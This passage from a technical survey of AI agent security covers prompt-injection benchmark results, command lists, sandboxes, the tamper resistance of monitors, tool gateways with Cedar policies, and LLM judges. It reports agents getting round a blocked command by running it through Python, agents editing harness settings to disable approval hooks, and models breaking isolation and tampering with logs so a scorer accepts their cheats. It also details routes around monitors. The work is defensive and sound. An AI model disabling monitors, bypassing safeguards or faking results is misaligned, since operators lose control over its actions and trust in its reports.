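| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |

The attack rates here count checks rather than trials, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half the trials ended in a successful attack. The scheduler task has five attack checks per trial and the other task for automatic approval has one, so the scheduler task accounts for five sixths of that row's attack figure. Checks from the same trial also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks would. Every harness ran the same model, GLM-5.2. A model that ignored more of the planted steps would have lower attack rates even without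 any mechanism, and each mechanism might reduce them by less.

In the trials without automatic approval, a second language model reviewed the harness's permission requests, so it could refuse only the actions the harness submitted. In Qwen Code, no attack checks succeeded, but only 50% of task checks passed, compared with 94.6% under automatic approval. In Codex, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded. Codex may have asked for permission less often, or the reviewer may have granted more of its requests, but these rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

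### Command lists against sandboxes

The evidence for matching text with a denylist comes from only one of the two tasks. In the other, no attack check succeeded even without a denylist. Where attacks did work, the denylists cut successes from 100 of 120 checks to 3. They also protected the legitimate work, because some agents without a denylist copied signing keys into the reports they had to deliver. However, the planted instructions were for a particular kind of command, and the lists contained patterns for it. gptme has a built-in denylist that users cannot switch off, yet 24 of 30 attack checks in this task still succeeded against it, about the same rate as in other harnesses with no denylist.

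Half of the attack checks still succeeded under allowlists, which should be stricter because they block everything they don't name. The rate ranged from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95% in gptme. In one Qwen Code trial, the project's documents contained an instruction to run an unauthorised checking program. The harness blocked it, but the agent finished the legitimate checks and then ran the program through Python, which was on the allowlist. All three attack checks succeeded, along with all six task checks. In another trial, the agent completed the task without running the program.

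The planted documents supplied the bad step, but the agent found the way around the refusal by itself while trying to complete what it treated as part of the job. An allowlist can therefore fail even if the attacker knows nothing about it. An allowlist that permits an interpreter such as Python by name also, in effect, permits almost any other program, because the interpreter can run it.

Zhu and colleagues group mechanisms by what they restrict, regardless of which component enforces the restriction. Command lists match text, whereas the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox settings, which include path restriction, network isolation and read-only mode. Codex has both kinds of mechanism, so it allows a rough comparison within one harness. Its allowlist reduced successful attack checks from 95% to 80%, while path restriction and network isolation each reduced them from 100% to zero. The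 tasks and attacks differed between mechanisms, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zheng and colleagues compared tool-level and kernel-level checks more directly with ActPlane.

Path restriction is also a mechanism whose name reveals little about it. The planted steps in these tasks ran helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted directories.

| Harness | Attack checks that succeeded, path restriction off | On |
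|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gptme | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen Code | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot always restrict paths, yet at least 90% of the attack checks succeeded in both. In Claude Code, turning on path restriction as configured in these trials gave no measurable protection from this kind of attack, probably because file rules do not cover a program that opens files itself, a limit described in Anthropic's documentation. The average for path restriction, a fall from 95% to 46.9%, does not match the results for any of these products.

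The sandboxed settings also blocked legitimate work. With network isolation on, an agent could not download the packages that one of the tasks required. Across both network tasks, the agents passed 162 fewer task checks, and 161 of those checks involved required network access. The isolation blocked both the malicious connection and the legitimate download because it does not distinguish between their purposes.

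### Taking the shell away

A simpler response is not to give the agent a shell. If each tool does one thing and takes a few typed arguments, such as an order number and an amount, then the call describes the effect well and R shrinks towards H. Harnesses make this easy. In Claude Code, a deny rule for the whole shell tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the model cannot call it, whereas a rule for particular commands leaves the tool in place. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that shows each sub-agent only the tools on its own list. OpenDev also has a planning mode in which the main agent has only tools that read.

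Removing only some of the broad tools achieves less. Anthropic points out that if Claude Code's web tool is limited to certain domains but the shell is still available, shell programs can reach any address.

The MCP permission results in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* give some support to narrow tools. In two of the three tasks, the attack needed a privileged tool that the legitimate work did not. Limiting permissions to approved tools reduced successful attack checks from 53 of 60 to none in one task, and from 47 of 60 to 10 in the other, all 10 in gptme. The agents still passed nearly all the checks on their legitimate work. But a short list of tools offers little protection if one of them can do most of what the attacker wants. In the third task, the agent investigated a case in a database, and some of the tools it kept could also change protected records. There, the permissions only reduced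 successful attack checks from 196 of 240 to 185.

No trial in the benchmark measured how removing the shell itself affects coding work. Read-only mode gives some idea of the effect of a severe restriction. It cut the share of task checks passed from 69.8% to 35.8%, mainly because the tasks required lasting changes to files. An agent without a shell would probably lose less, because it could still edit files, but it could not build the project or try out its changes.

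A developer might then add a narrow tool that only runs the project's tests and takes no arguments the agent could abuse. This usually leaves the gap open, because a coding agent can edit the tests, and the tool runs whatever code the agent puts in them. A tool is narrow enough to close the gap only if the agent cannot change the code that the tool runs.

Even when an agent has no tool that runs code, a file tool can have the same problem if another program on the machine later executes a file the agent wrote. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a script that git, the version-control program, runs automatically at each commit. If the file tool can reach the monitor's settings, the agent may be able to change the monitor as well.

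The shop's support agent does not edit code, so it probably doesn't need a shell. If it has only the file tool, the refund tool and a messaging tool, a hook can enforce Rule B. The shop has to make sure that no tool server sends data out by itself and that the agent cannot reach the file through another tool. It also has to look closely at hosted tools, such as web search. A search sends its query to an outside host, and the query can contain a customer's name, so an agent with access to both the customer file and an unchecked search tool can still break the rule.

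## Can the agent alter or switch off a monitor that runs beside it?

The shop's hook protects customer data only while it stays unaltered, and an agent with a file tool or a shell may be able to alter it. Anderson's first requirement, tamper resistance, has to cover the monitor's code, rules and records.

### How SASI protected its own checks

Merging a monitor into a program (inlining) gives up the hardware protection of a separate address space. Schneider and colleagues therefore require that something prevent the program from bypassing the merged code. SASI, the Cornell prototype, met this requirement differently on each of its two platforms.

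On x86, machine code can try to write to any address in its process and jump to any instruction there. It might overwrite the variable that records a file read, or jump past the test that comes before a send. SASI prevented both with another inlined policy, software fault isolation, which kept the program from reading, writing or jumping outside its assigned memory regions. In effect, this also protected the inlined checks. The protection depended on the compiler, though, because SASI worked with gcc, whose output does not modify itself and uses only the variables and jump targets that gcc has labelled. The program also had to behave the same after SASI inserted extra instructions.

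The Java version relied on type safety. SASI gave its added variables names and types that made them inaccessible to the program. Java's virtual machine forbids jumps to unlabelled instructions, and SASI's added code contained no labels, so the program could not jump into it or around it. SASI's policies also had to forbid two Java features that would have undone this protection. Reflection lets a running program inspect and use its own classes and variables by name, and dynamic class loading brings in new code while the program runs.

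### Text and code

A monitor in an agent harness is easier to protect than SASI's checks, which ran in the same memory as the program they had to contain. A model's output reaches the harness as text, which cannot change a hook unless a bug in the harness lets the text run as code.

This protection disappears when the harness offers a tool that runs code in its own process. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation and source code of popular agent software and found that some of it comes close to this by default. Letta, a server for agents with long-term memory, runs tools inside its own process unless a developer chooses a sandbox. The smolagents library has a built-in Python executor, which its developers warn is not a security sandbox. Python also lacks bans like SASI's. It allows reflection, and code in the interpreter can usually replace functions in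 other parts of the program while it runs.

Agenra, the policy language with a proved core, has this limit too. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues enforce that boundary through the identity of Python objects within one process, which, they write, "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". They require the operator to protect the monitor, and the path from it to the tools, from modification. This requirement is reasonable in their report task, because the agent can only name stored values and request tools. If a developer added a tool that ran Python in the same process, the agent's code could call the mail tool without going through the core, even though the proofs about the core would still be correct.

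### Settings, hook lists and rule files

Most agents that can tamper with a monitor would not need access to its memory to do so. A program could not influence the policy that SASI's rewriter applied to it, but a harness reads its policy from a settings file that lists the hooks to run and the permissions to apply. An agent that can write to that file can change which checks the harness runs, and removing a hook's entry disables the hook as thoroughly as rewriting its code.

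Coding agents often have this kind of access for good reasons. A project can keep its own harness settings in the folder where the agent works. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that frontier coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration. They describe "progressive envelope degradation", in which an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. Each change might look reasonable to a reviewer who sees it in isolation. A monitor that judges one call at a time has the same difficulty, and after the third change it may no longer be able to check that tool's calls.

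Taneja and Weber (2026) are unusually open in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* about how exposed a local hook is. Their monitor, OATS, sorts each command into one of 33 classes of consequence, such as credential access or a destructive shell command. It then uses the agent's track record to decide whether the agent may take that class of action unattended. They tested it on 53 skills (packages of instructions for agents) that a public registry had cleared even though each documented an action that OATS always holds or blocks. The agent attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the hook stopped it every time.

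That agent was following instructions, not trying to defeat the hook. Taneja and Weber assume that nobody has compromised the hook's configuration entry, the hook program or the ledger of past decisions, and they defend none of these against the agent. An agent with a local shell can edit the configuration that installs the hook. Taneja and Weber conclude that their design only partly meets Anderson's tamper-resistance requirement, and that fully meeting it would require operating system protection that OATS does not have.

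OATS protects its records from undetected changes. Every decision produces a receipt with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the receipt's contents. Each receipt also includes the previous receipt's digest and is signed with a key that the operator holds. If someone edits an old receipt without the key, the ledger no longer verifies. But if the agent disables the hook, OATS stops producing receipts, and those already in the ledger remain valid. To notice the gap, the operator has to compare the ledger with independent evidence of what the agent has been doing.

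### How far away the monitor has to be

The general condition for tamper resistance is easy to write down. Let M be everything that determines whether the monitor runs, what verdicts it gives and what it records. Let W be everything that the agent can change. W begins with whatever the agent's tools can write to or stop. If the agent can change the code or settings of some program, then W also includes whatever that program can change, and so on until nothing new appears. The monitor is tamper-resistant if the two sets have nothing in common:

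W ∩ M = ∅

The step about other programs is easy to overlook. If a scheduled job runs a script from the project folder with administrator rights, an agent that can edit the script can change whatever an administrator can, even though none of its own tools has those rights. This method may overestimate W, because control over a program's settings does not always give control over everything the program can do, but overestimating W is safer than underestimating it.

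An operator can protect the monitor from the agent by moving the monitor elsewhere or by reducing what the agent can change. Systems differ a good deal in how far they separate the two.

| Separation | What code run by the agent may still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same address space | The monitor's code, rules and state | Agenra, if a tool runs Python in its process |
| Separate process, same user account | The monitor's files, its entry in the settings, whether it keeps running | OATS |
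| Separate account, or a restricted process for the agent's code | Whatever the operating system's permissions leave open | Settings that only an administrator can edit |
| Separate machine with its own credentials | Only what it can do through the requests that the machine accepts | A remote policy server |

Running the monitor as a separate process protects its memory, but operating systems mostly grant file permissions to user accounts rather than to individual processes. If the harness, the hook and the agent's shell all run under the developer's account, the shell can edit the hook's files and can usually stop its process.

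An administrator can store the rules and the hook program under an account that the agent cannot use, so that the harness can read them but not change them. This prevents the agent from changing the rules by editing a settings file, provided that the harness gives the locked file priority over settings in the project folder and the developer's account cannot run commands as an administrator. On a developer's own laptop, the account often can. The lock also only prevents changes to the files, so another program that the agent starts from the shell might ignore them.

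The alternative is to leave the monitor where it is and restrict the agent's code. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a feature that runs model-written code inside its own process boundary and limits the files and network domains that code can reach. Microsoft recommends the feature for coding agents, where developers need quick responses, and GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted it. How well it protects a monitor depends on which files the agent is permitted to change. If the agent can write anywhere in the project folder and the monitor's settings are stored there, the agent can still change them.

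An agent's file tools and shell cannot reach a monitor on another machine, as long as the agent has no credentials for that machine. The monitor's machine is also a good place to keep the credentials that an action needs, so that the agent cannot act without the monitor. This separation protects the monitor only if the agent cannot break through it. Gertler and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. Agents also tried to tamper with logs so that a scorer would accept their cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

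### The dispute over Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project announced in April 2026, checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026) calls the toolkit "the kernel" for AI agents and compares its trust levels to a processor's privilege levels.

Zou and colleagues think this comparison is overstated. The core policy engine is a library that developers import into the agent's own process. A compromised agent, or any other code with access to the interpreter, could change the policy in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly. Zou and colleagues make an exception for AgentMesh, the part of the toolkit that establishes agents' identities, because it does so outside the process.

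Microsoft agrees with much of this. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not isolation by the operating system or hardware, and recommends containers and network policies as a further layer to catch escape attempts. The two sides therefore agree on the facts about the library, and calling it a kernel is misleading.

However, in the same post, mosiddi also describes running the policy engine as a sidecar instead of a library. A sidecar is a second container, which the agent's container contacts over a local network connection. The objection about a shared process doesn't apply here, because the agent's code can't overwrite the engine's memory. It also can't edit the policy files unless the two containers share them.

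Moving the engine into a sidecar container protects its code but doesn't by itself force the agent to use it. If the harness requests a verdict from the sidecar and then runs the tool itself, a compromised harness can skip the check or misreport what has happened so far. The engine is stateless, which means it keeps no record between requests, so each request has to supply its own context. A check for Rule B would therefore depend on the harness to report that the agent has read customers.csv.

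AIOS, a research system that runs agents on a shared server, has a similar weakness. Its agents are supposed to reach models, memory and tools through a kernel interface that resembles system calls, but nothing forces them to use it. According to Zou and colleagues, agents hosted on the server share its Python address space and can bypass the interface. Agents that connect from elsewhere use a web address that requires no authentication.

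Zou and colleagues conclude that a monitor can be a library, a gateway or a sidecar, so long as the agent has no other route to its models, tools and stored data. A leftover password or direct access to the disk is enough to break the guarantee. This is a better criterion than whether the monitor runs in a separate process, but it raises a problem for their own design, AgentKernel. It can run as an embedded library, and any code that the agent ran in that process would have the same opportunities that they point out in Microsoft's toolkit. They answer that the agent has no direct connections or credentials, but they list this as an assumption that whoever deploys the system must make true. They have not yet tested the design under attack.

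### Switching a monitor off without breaking it

A monitor can also stop protecting anything while its code remains intact. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four configurations that leave an agent effectively ungoverned:

- The operator has loaded no policies, in which case the engine allows every action.
- A permissive mode meant for testing is still on in production.
- Somebody has registered a tool under an unexpected name, so rules that match the usual name miss it.
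- A developer has imported the toolkit but never configured it.

Microsoft warns that in the last case a dashboard can show the agent as "governed" even though no rule applies to it. Microsoft presents these as mistakes by operators and developers, but an agent that can edit the configuration or register tools could also cause some of them. Tool names and policy folders are therefore part of M, just as the engine's code is.

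By default, the toolkit refuses an action if it hits an error while evaluating a policy, but allows the action if it has no policy. The toolkit also has a strict mode that blocks everything without explicit permission, so a missing policy or an unfamiliar tool name leads to a refusal. Strict mode is a setting, so it helps only if the agent cannot change it.

Some systems allow agents to change the rules by design. The toolkit gives each agent a trust score of up to 1,000. New agents start at the lowest of four levels, with read-only access, and can move up. By default, an agent with a score of 900 or more has full system access and can modify policies, so the engine is not tamper-resistant against that agent, wherever the engine runs. Organisations can change the levels and thresholds. To have a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, they would have to prevent every agent it governs from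 modifying policies.

### When the harness is safe enough

The shop's support agent can probably keep its monitor in the harness, because the agent has no shell and none of its tools runs code that it can edit. The shop should limit the file tool to the folders that the agent needs, keep the harness's settings, hook scripts and logs elsewhere, and make sure that no other program runs files from the agent's folders. The agent then cannot change the monitor, even though they share a process. The shop should check plugins as carefully as the harness, because a plugin that runs code inside the harness process becomes part of the trusted computing base.

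A hook is still useful against ordinary mistakes when a coding agent has an unrestricted shell under the developer's account, as the OATS trial suggests, but it is a weak defence against an agent under an attacker's influence. An agent that works around a refusal on its own, as one did in the allowlist trials by Zhu and colleagues, might also edit the setting that blocks it.

If the shop later adds a shell, it could keep the refund rule in the harness and run shell commands under a separate account, or in a sandbox that cannot write to the settings, the hook scripts or the logs. This would work only if the shell has no credentials of its own for the refund service. Rule B would need more protection, because a script can break it without tampering with the hook.

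## What does a tool gateway enforce, and what does it miss?

The shop's refund tool runs on a separate server, so the shop can put a tool gateway in front of it and enforce Rule A there. An agent with a shell might edit a hook's settings, but it can't access the gateway's files. The shop also doesn't need to change the harness. However, the gateway has to make its decisions using only the messages that reach it.

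### One refund call, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A policy engine attached to the gateway decides which calls may pass. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can set the engine's rules without modifying the agent's code.

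Suppose a customer demands $620 back and the agent calls the refund tool. The gateway handles the call in five steps:

1. It authenticates the caller. In AgentCore, the caller is either a user whose identity and attributes come from a signed token, or an identity in AWS's own access system.
2. It parses the message. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over HTTP have repeated the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the body, as Model Context Protocol explains. Rule A also depends on the amount, so here the gateway has to read the arguments.
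3. It asks the policy engine for a decision.
4. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool server with whatever credentials the server requires. If not, the agent gets an error and the server never receives the call.
5. It receives the result before the agent does, and can record or inspect it. AgentCore can run guardrails on the result, which are checks that score text for problems such as prompt attacks.

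The headers in step 2 carry a small risk. If the gateway reads the tool's name from the header and the server reads it from the body, a malformed request could get approval for one tool and run another. The draft Model Context Protocol specification requires the protocol version in the header to match the one in the body. A gateway that authorises calls by the tool name in the header needs an equally strict check that the tool names match.

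Agents usually ask the gateway for a list of tools before they call any. AgentCore omits from that list the tools that the policies would always deny. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. However, a model might guess a tool's name or find it in a planted document, so protection depends on the refusal in step 3.

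### Rule A as a policy

AgentCore's policies are based on Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Each policy either permits or forbids something. It names a caller (the principal), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. In AgentCore, each MCP tool is an action and the gateway is the resource. The shop could write Rule A like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
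  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ARN-OF-SHOP-GATEWAY"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

AWS publishes a similar policy for a refund agent. To combine policies, Cedar denies by default and lets any forbid override every permit. If P(r) is the set of permit policies that match a request r, and F(r) the set of forbid policies that match it, then

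allow(r) ⇔ P(r) ≠ ∅ and F(r) = ∅

The $620 refund matches no permit, so the engine denies it. An engine with no policies denies everything, unlike Microsoft's toolkit with its default settings. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

Under this formula, a new permit can only widen what the agent may do, and a new forbid can only narrow it. The policy above therefore doesn't guarantee a $500 limit. If a colleague later adds a permit for all refunds to premium customers, a $620 refund to a premium customer will pass, even though nobody has changed the policy for Rule A. To make $500 a firm ceiling, the shop should add a forbid policy for amounts of $500 or more. Both policies assume that the refund tool takes amounts in whole dollars. If it takes cents, the same text sets the limit at $5.

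Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so AWS can translate a set of policies into formulas and check them for all possible requests at once. In one AWS example, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The policy now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, though the added condition might make it look stricter. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. Agenra's checker looks for the opposite problem, revisions that break existing tasks. Cedar's analysis can't determine whether the author of a new policy typed 5,000 but meant 500.

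### Which facts a policy can read

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what information a policy can use. According to *Schema constraints*, the only context is the tool's input, except that guardrails can also read output. The *Policy authoring guide* also lists the time, guardrail scores and earlier events in the same session. The guide is probably more current, since it covers Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in the same week as the July 2026 version of MCP.

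Some of these facts are more trustworthy than others. The caller's attributes come from the signed token, so the model can't alter them, but the arguments come from the model. This doesn't matter for the amount, because the refund tool pays out the same number that the gateway checked. But another of AWS's example policies forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and it reads the order date from the arguments too. If the agent supplies a false date within the 90 days, the gateway approves the call. A gateway can limit an agent's requests but can't verify the facts in them, so the refund service has to look up the order date itself.

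### When the route is compulsory

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises enforcement that "remains reliable regardless of how the agent is implemented", but this covers actions that go through the gateway. Changing the agent's code doesn't affect the gateway's decision on a call it receives, but it may allow a call to bypass the gateway. If the agent has a shell and somebody has left a password for the refund service on its machine, a script can issue the refund directly.

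An operator can close this route in two ways. The first is to block outgoing network traffic from the agent's machine, except to the gateway. The block must cover every process the agent can start, and the agent must not be able to lift it. The second is to make the refund service accept only the gateway's credentials and give the agent a separate credential that works only at the gateway.

Each measure suits a different kind of rule. Let Rₛ be the actions that change anything at a service s, and G the actions that pass through the gateway. For that service, complete mediation means

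Rₛ ⊆ G

Meeting this condition is much easier than covering everything the agent can do. If only the gateway has working credentials, the condition can hold even for an agent with an unrestricted shell and an open network, because the agent's scripts can't log in to the service. The shop can therefore enforce Rule A through credentials alone, as long as it finds and revokes every old password or key that the refund service still accepts.

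Credentials don't help with Rule B, which forbids sending to any outside host. An attacker's server will accept data from anyone, so the shop also has to control the network. According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, for example, Google's Agent Gateway checks a registry of approved tools, agents and other destinations before it allows a connection. Even with this check, an approved destination may be able to pass data on to an outside host.

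Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish mandatory from best-effort routing. Their gateway only records calls, but the distinction also applies to gateways that block calls. A proxy beside the agent, combined with network rules, can make routing mandatory, while a library inside the agent's runtime typically provides only best-effort coverage.

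Mandatory routing also lets an operator infer from the gateway's log what an agent didn't do. If the log has no record of a refund, the agent didn't issue one. Under best-effort routing, the agent could have issued the refund without going through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the log with an inventory of the agent's tools, because if a tool produces no events during a task, the agent may have bypassed the gateway. A best-effort gateway can still block ordinary mistakes, since an agent that isn't looking for another route will usually call the tool through the gateway.

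### ARM and its deployment assumption

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a research prototype that runs as an MCP proxy. Chinaei claims it has all three of Anderson's properties. ARM is the only proxy between the agent and its tool servers, so every call passes through it. It runs in a separate process, so the agent can't change its rules. It is about 910 lines of Python and applies fixed rules without consulting a language model, so it is easier to analyse.

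ARM maintains a graph of the session's tool calls, their results and the calls it has refused. Every piece of data d has a trust level τ(d), and a call c is only as trustworthy as the least trusted data in its history:

MinTrust(c) = min { τ(d) : d is an ancestor of c }

Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email, runs it through a formatting tool and tries to send the result to the finance department. The formatted text still has the email's low trust level, so ARM blocks the message.

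The refused calls are in the graph because a refusal can leak information. In Chinaei's main example, planted instructions tell an agent to read a protected system file. ARM refuses, but the agent learns from the refusal that the file exists and tries to email this to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file itself. ARM links each refused call to the next call and blocks that one too. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a similar rule, written by hand, that forbids a transfer of funds if the gateway denied a balance lookup in the previous three minutes.

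ARM stopped all three attacks Chinaei constructed, and a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. Chinaei designed each attack so that stopping it required a feature the simpler version lacked. Chinaei has not yet tested ARM at scale with live agents or measured how many legitimate calls it blocks. That number could be high, because an agent may have a good reason for the call it makes after a refusal.

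Chinaei concedes that ARM provides complete mediation only if whoever deploys it routes every call through the proxy, which the code alone can't guarantee. If an agent doesn't use MCP, its own software has to call ARM before each tool runs. ARM is then an in-process monitor, and a faulty or compromised harness can skip it.

To build its graph, ARM must also be given a list of the earlier results that went into each call. A proxy may not be able to work out this list from the arguments it receives, because the model may have copied, reworded or combined text to produce them. If the harness supplies the list, ARM relies on the harness to get it right.

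### Rule B with and without the file behind the gateway

Plain Cedar can't express Rule B because its answer to a request doesn't depend on what happened before. Dogwood adds conditions about earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the gateway fills in these conditions from a record of past calls before Cedar decides.

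Suppose the shop moves its customer records into a service behind the gateway, and the agent can read them only through an MCP tool called read_customers. If email is the agent's only way to send anything out, and the email tool is also behind the gateway, the shop can write:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ARN-OF-SHOP-GATEWAY"
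)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___read_customers"::request{
      eventResource: resource }
};
```

This policy is stricter than Rule B, because it also blocks email to the shop's own staff. It checks requests, which the gateway records when it authorises a call. The gateway records a response only after the tool has finished, so a policy that checked responses might let an email through before the gateway had recorded the read. InfoQ describes the same problem with a policy meant to cap transfers at $5,000. If an agent makes three $2,000 transfers at the same time, a policy that adds up responses finds none yet and allows all three, while one that adds up requests denies the third.

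The policy's conditions are also limited to events from the same session and can look back at most 24 hours. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. The agent's conversation or memory may still contain the customer data. AWS therefore warns against relying on such limits if the caller controls its own session identifier. Editing a temporal policy also ends open sessions, and their history is lost.

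The shop could close part of this gap by having a component outside the agent's reach assign the identifiers. Mishra and Sharad propose a similar design, in which the gateway issues or validates an identifier for each delegated task and binds it to an authenticated user. Dogwood also lacks some of Cedar's advantages. The gateway has to store the history securely, and AWS's formal analysis doesn't work on policies with temporal conditions.

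In the shop's original setup, customers.csv is on the agent's disk. The agent opens it with the built-in file tool, which sends nothing to the gateway, and later calls the email tool. The gateway records only the email call. Its record would be the same if the agent had opened only the product list, so the gateway must block the email in both cases or allow it in both, whatever language its policies are written in. The shop could have the harness report each local read, but Rule B would then depend on the harness, as it does with Microsoft's sidecar.

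Other actions are also partly or wholly invisible to a gateway:

| What happens | What the gateway receives |
|---|---|
| A shell script uploads a file to an outside host | Nothing, unless all network traffic has to pass through it |
| The agent saves customer data in its memory and uses it in a later session | Nothing, unless the memory is a tool behind the gateway |
| A sandbox runs code that the model wrote | At most the request to run the code |
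| The agent refunds an order that no customer complained about | A valid call with a permitted amount |
| A tool server does more than its description states | A normal call and a normal result |

An operator can move some of these actions behind the gateway. Agentic Community, an open-source project, documents a gateway whose Cedar policies also cover storing memories and running code. A policy can forbid running code, but it doesn't control what the code does once it is allowed to run. ARM can detect some changed tools by storing a digest of each tool's input format at first use and refusing later calls if the format changes. A server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same format would pass this check.

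### A judge that reads the conversation

The unwanted refund in the table is hard to stop because the call itself is normal and the mistake is visible only in the conversation. In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of semantic governance policies, in which a language model judges each proposed tool call. The model receives the call along with the user's prompt, the conversation and the list of tools. Google Cloud's *Overview* of the feature says the model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with rules the operator has written in plain English.

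*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. A Cedar policy could check the address, but it would have trouble detecting that an email contained unreleased results or that the user hadn't requested a deletion.

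Google's gateway intercepts the model's reply before the agent receives it, whereas an MCP gateway intercepts the tool call after the agent sends it. The reply contains every tool call the model proposes, so it should include calls to a local shell or file tool. If the shop's agent proposed to read customers.csv with its file tool, the judge would have that call in the conversation when the agent later proposed an email. Intercepting the reply could therefore restore some of the information that Rule B needs. But a command that only names a script doesn't show what the script does, either to the judge or to a hook.

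However, the judge gives weaker guarantees than Cedar. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. Like the language model in *Kairos*, the judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, and might be fooled by it. Any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, has to be in the agent's instructions or elsewhere in the judge's input.

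The judge can miss some calls. It doesn't evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece as the model produces them, so it doesn't protect agents that use streaming. The operator also has to list the request path of each model interface the agents use, and the judge would miss calls on any path left off the list. Its coverage depends on routing as much as an MCP gateway's does.

When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation that it can pass on to the user. This helps with honest mistakes, but Chinaei's example shows that a detailed refusal can also give information to an attacker.

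Google presents the judge as a supplement to access control. One of Google's sample rules limits automatic refunds to $75, but a Cedar policy is better for a limit like this because it gives the same result every time. A judge makes more sense for checking whether the customer asked for a refund, which Cedar can't do.

### The gateway as a target

Attackers can also target the gateway itself. It parses messages that may contain hostile text, and if routing depends on credentials, it has to store them for every service behind it. A flaw in a shared gateway may expose every agent that uses it, rather than the one agent that a harness flaw may expose. An outage also affects every agent.

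The protocol itself can have flaws. The July 2026 version of MCP fixed a flaw that could cause a client to mistake one authorisation server for another, and prohibited reusing client credentials across authorisation servers. Both changes matter to a gateway that connects to many tool servers, because it is a client of each one.

A gateway that keeps a history also has to protect that history. If someone deletes the record of a file read, Rule B no longer applies to that session. Dogwood's developers require operators to authenticate events, use trustworthy timestamps and keep each customer's history separate. AWS says Dogwood's open-source interpreter is for testing the language, not for authorisation in production.

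Neither ARM nor Mishra and Sharad's gateway is designed to withstand an attacker who has taken over the gateway itself; both leave that to whoever secures the deployment. A person could read all 910 lines of ARM's code, but its trusted computing base also includes the Python interpreter, a graph library and the software that handles MCP messages.

The shop can limit the damage by giving the gateway only the permissions its agents need. The refund service could also reject any refund of $500 or more requested from the gateway's account, so someone who took over the gateway still couldn't break Rule A.

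## What can a monitor in the operating system kernel enforce?

A gateway receives no message when a script on the agent's machine reads customers.csv and uploads it. A process must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or connect to a network, so a kernel monitor can check both steps, which the hook and the gateway miss. However, it gets a much poorer description of each action.

### What the kernel observes

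When the shop's agent runs its weekly sales script, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts Python. On Linux, each of these steps usually takes two system calls to the kernel. Fork copies the calling process, and exec loads a new program into the copy. A monitor that records both calls can build a tree of all the agent's descendant processes, whatever the original command looked like. It also receives the script's later requests to open customers.csv and connect to the analytics service.

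Most recent kernel monitors for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel without modifying it. Before a program loads, the kernel's verifier checks, among other things, that it will finish and that it touches only memory it may use. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs. Depending on where in the kernel it is attached, it can either only observe the event or also block it.

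### Lessons from Janus

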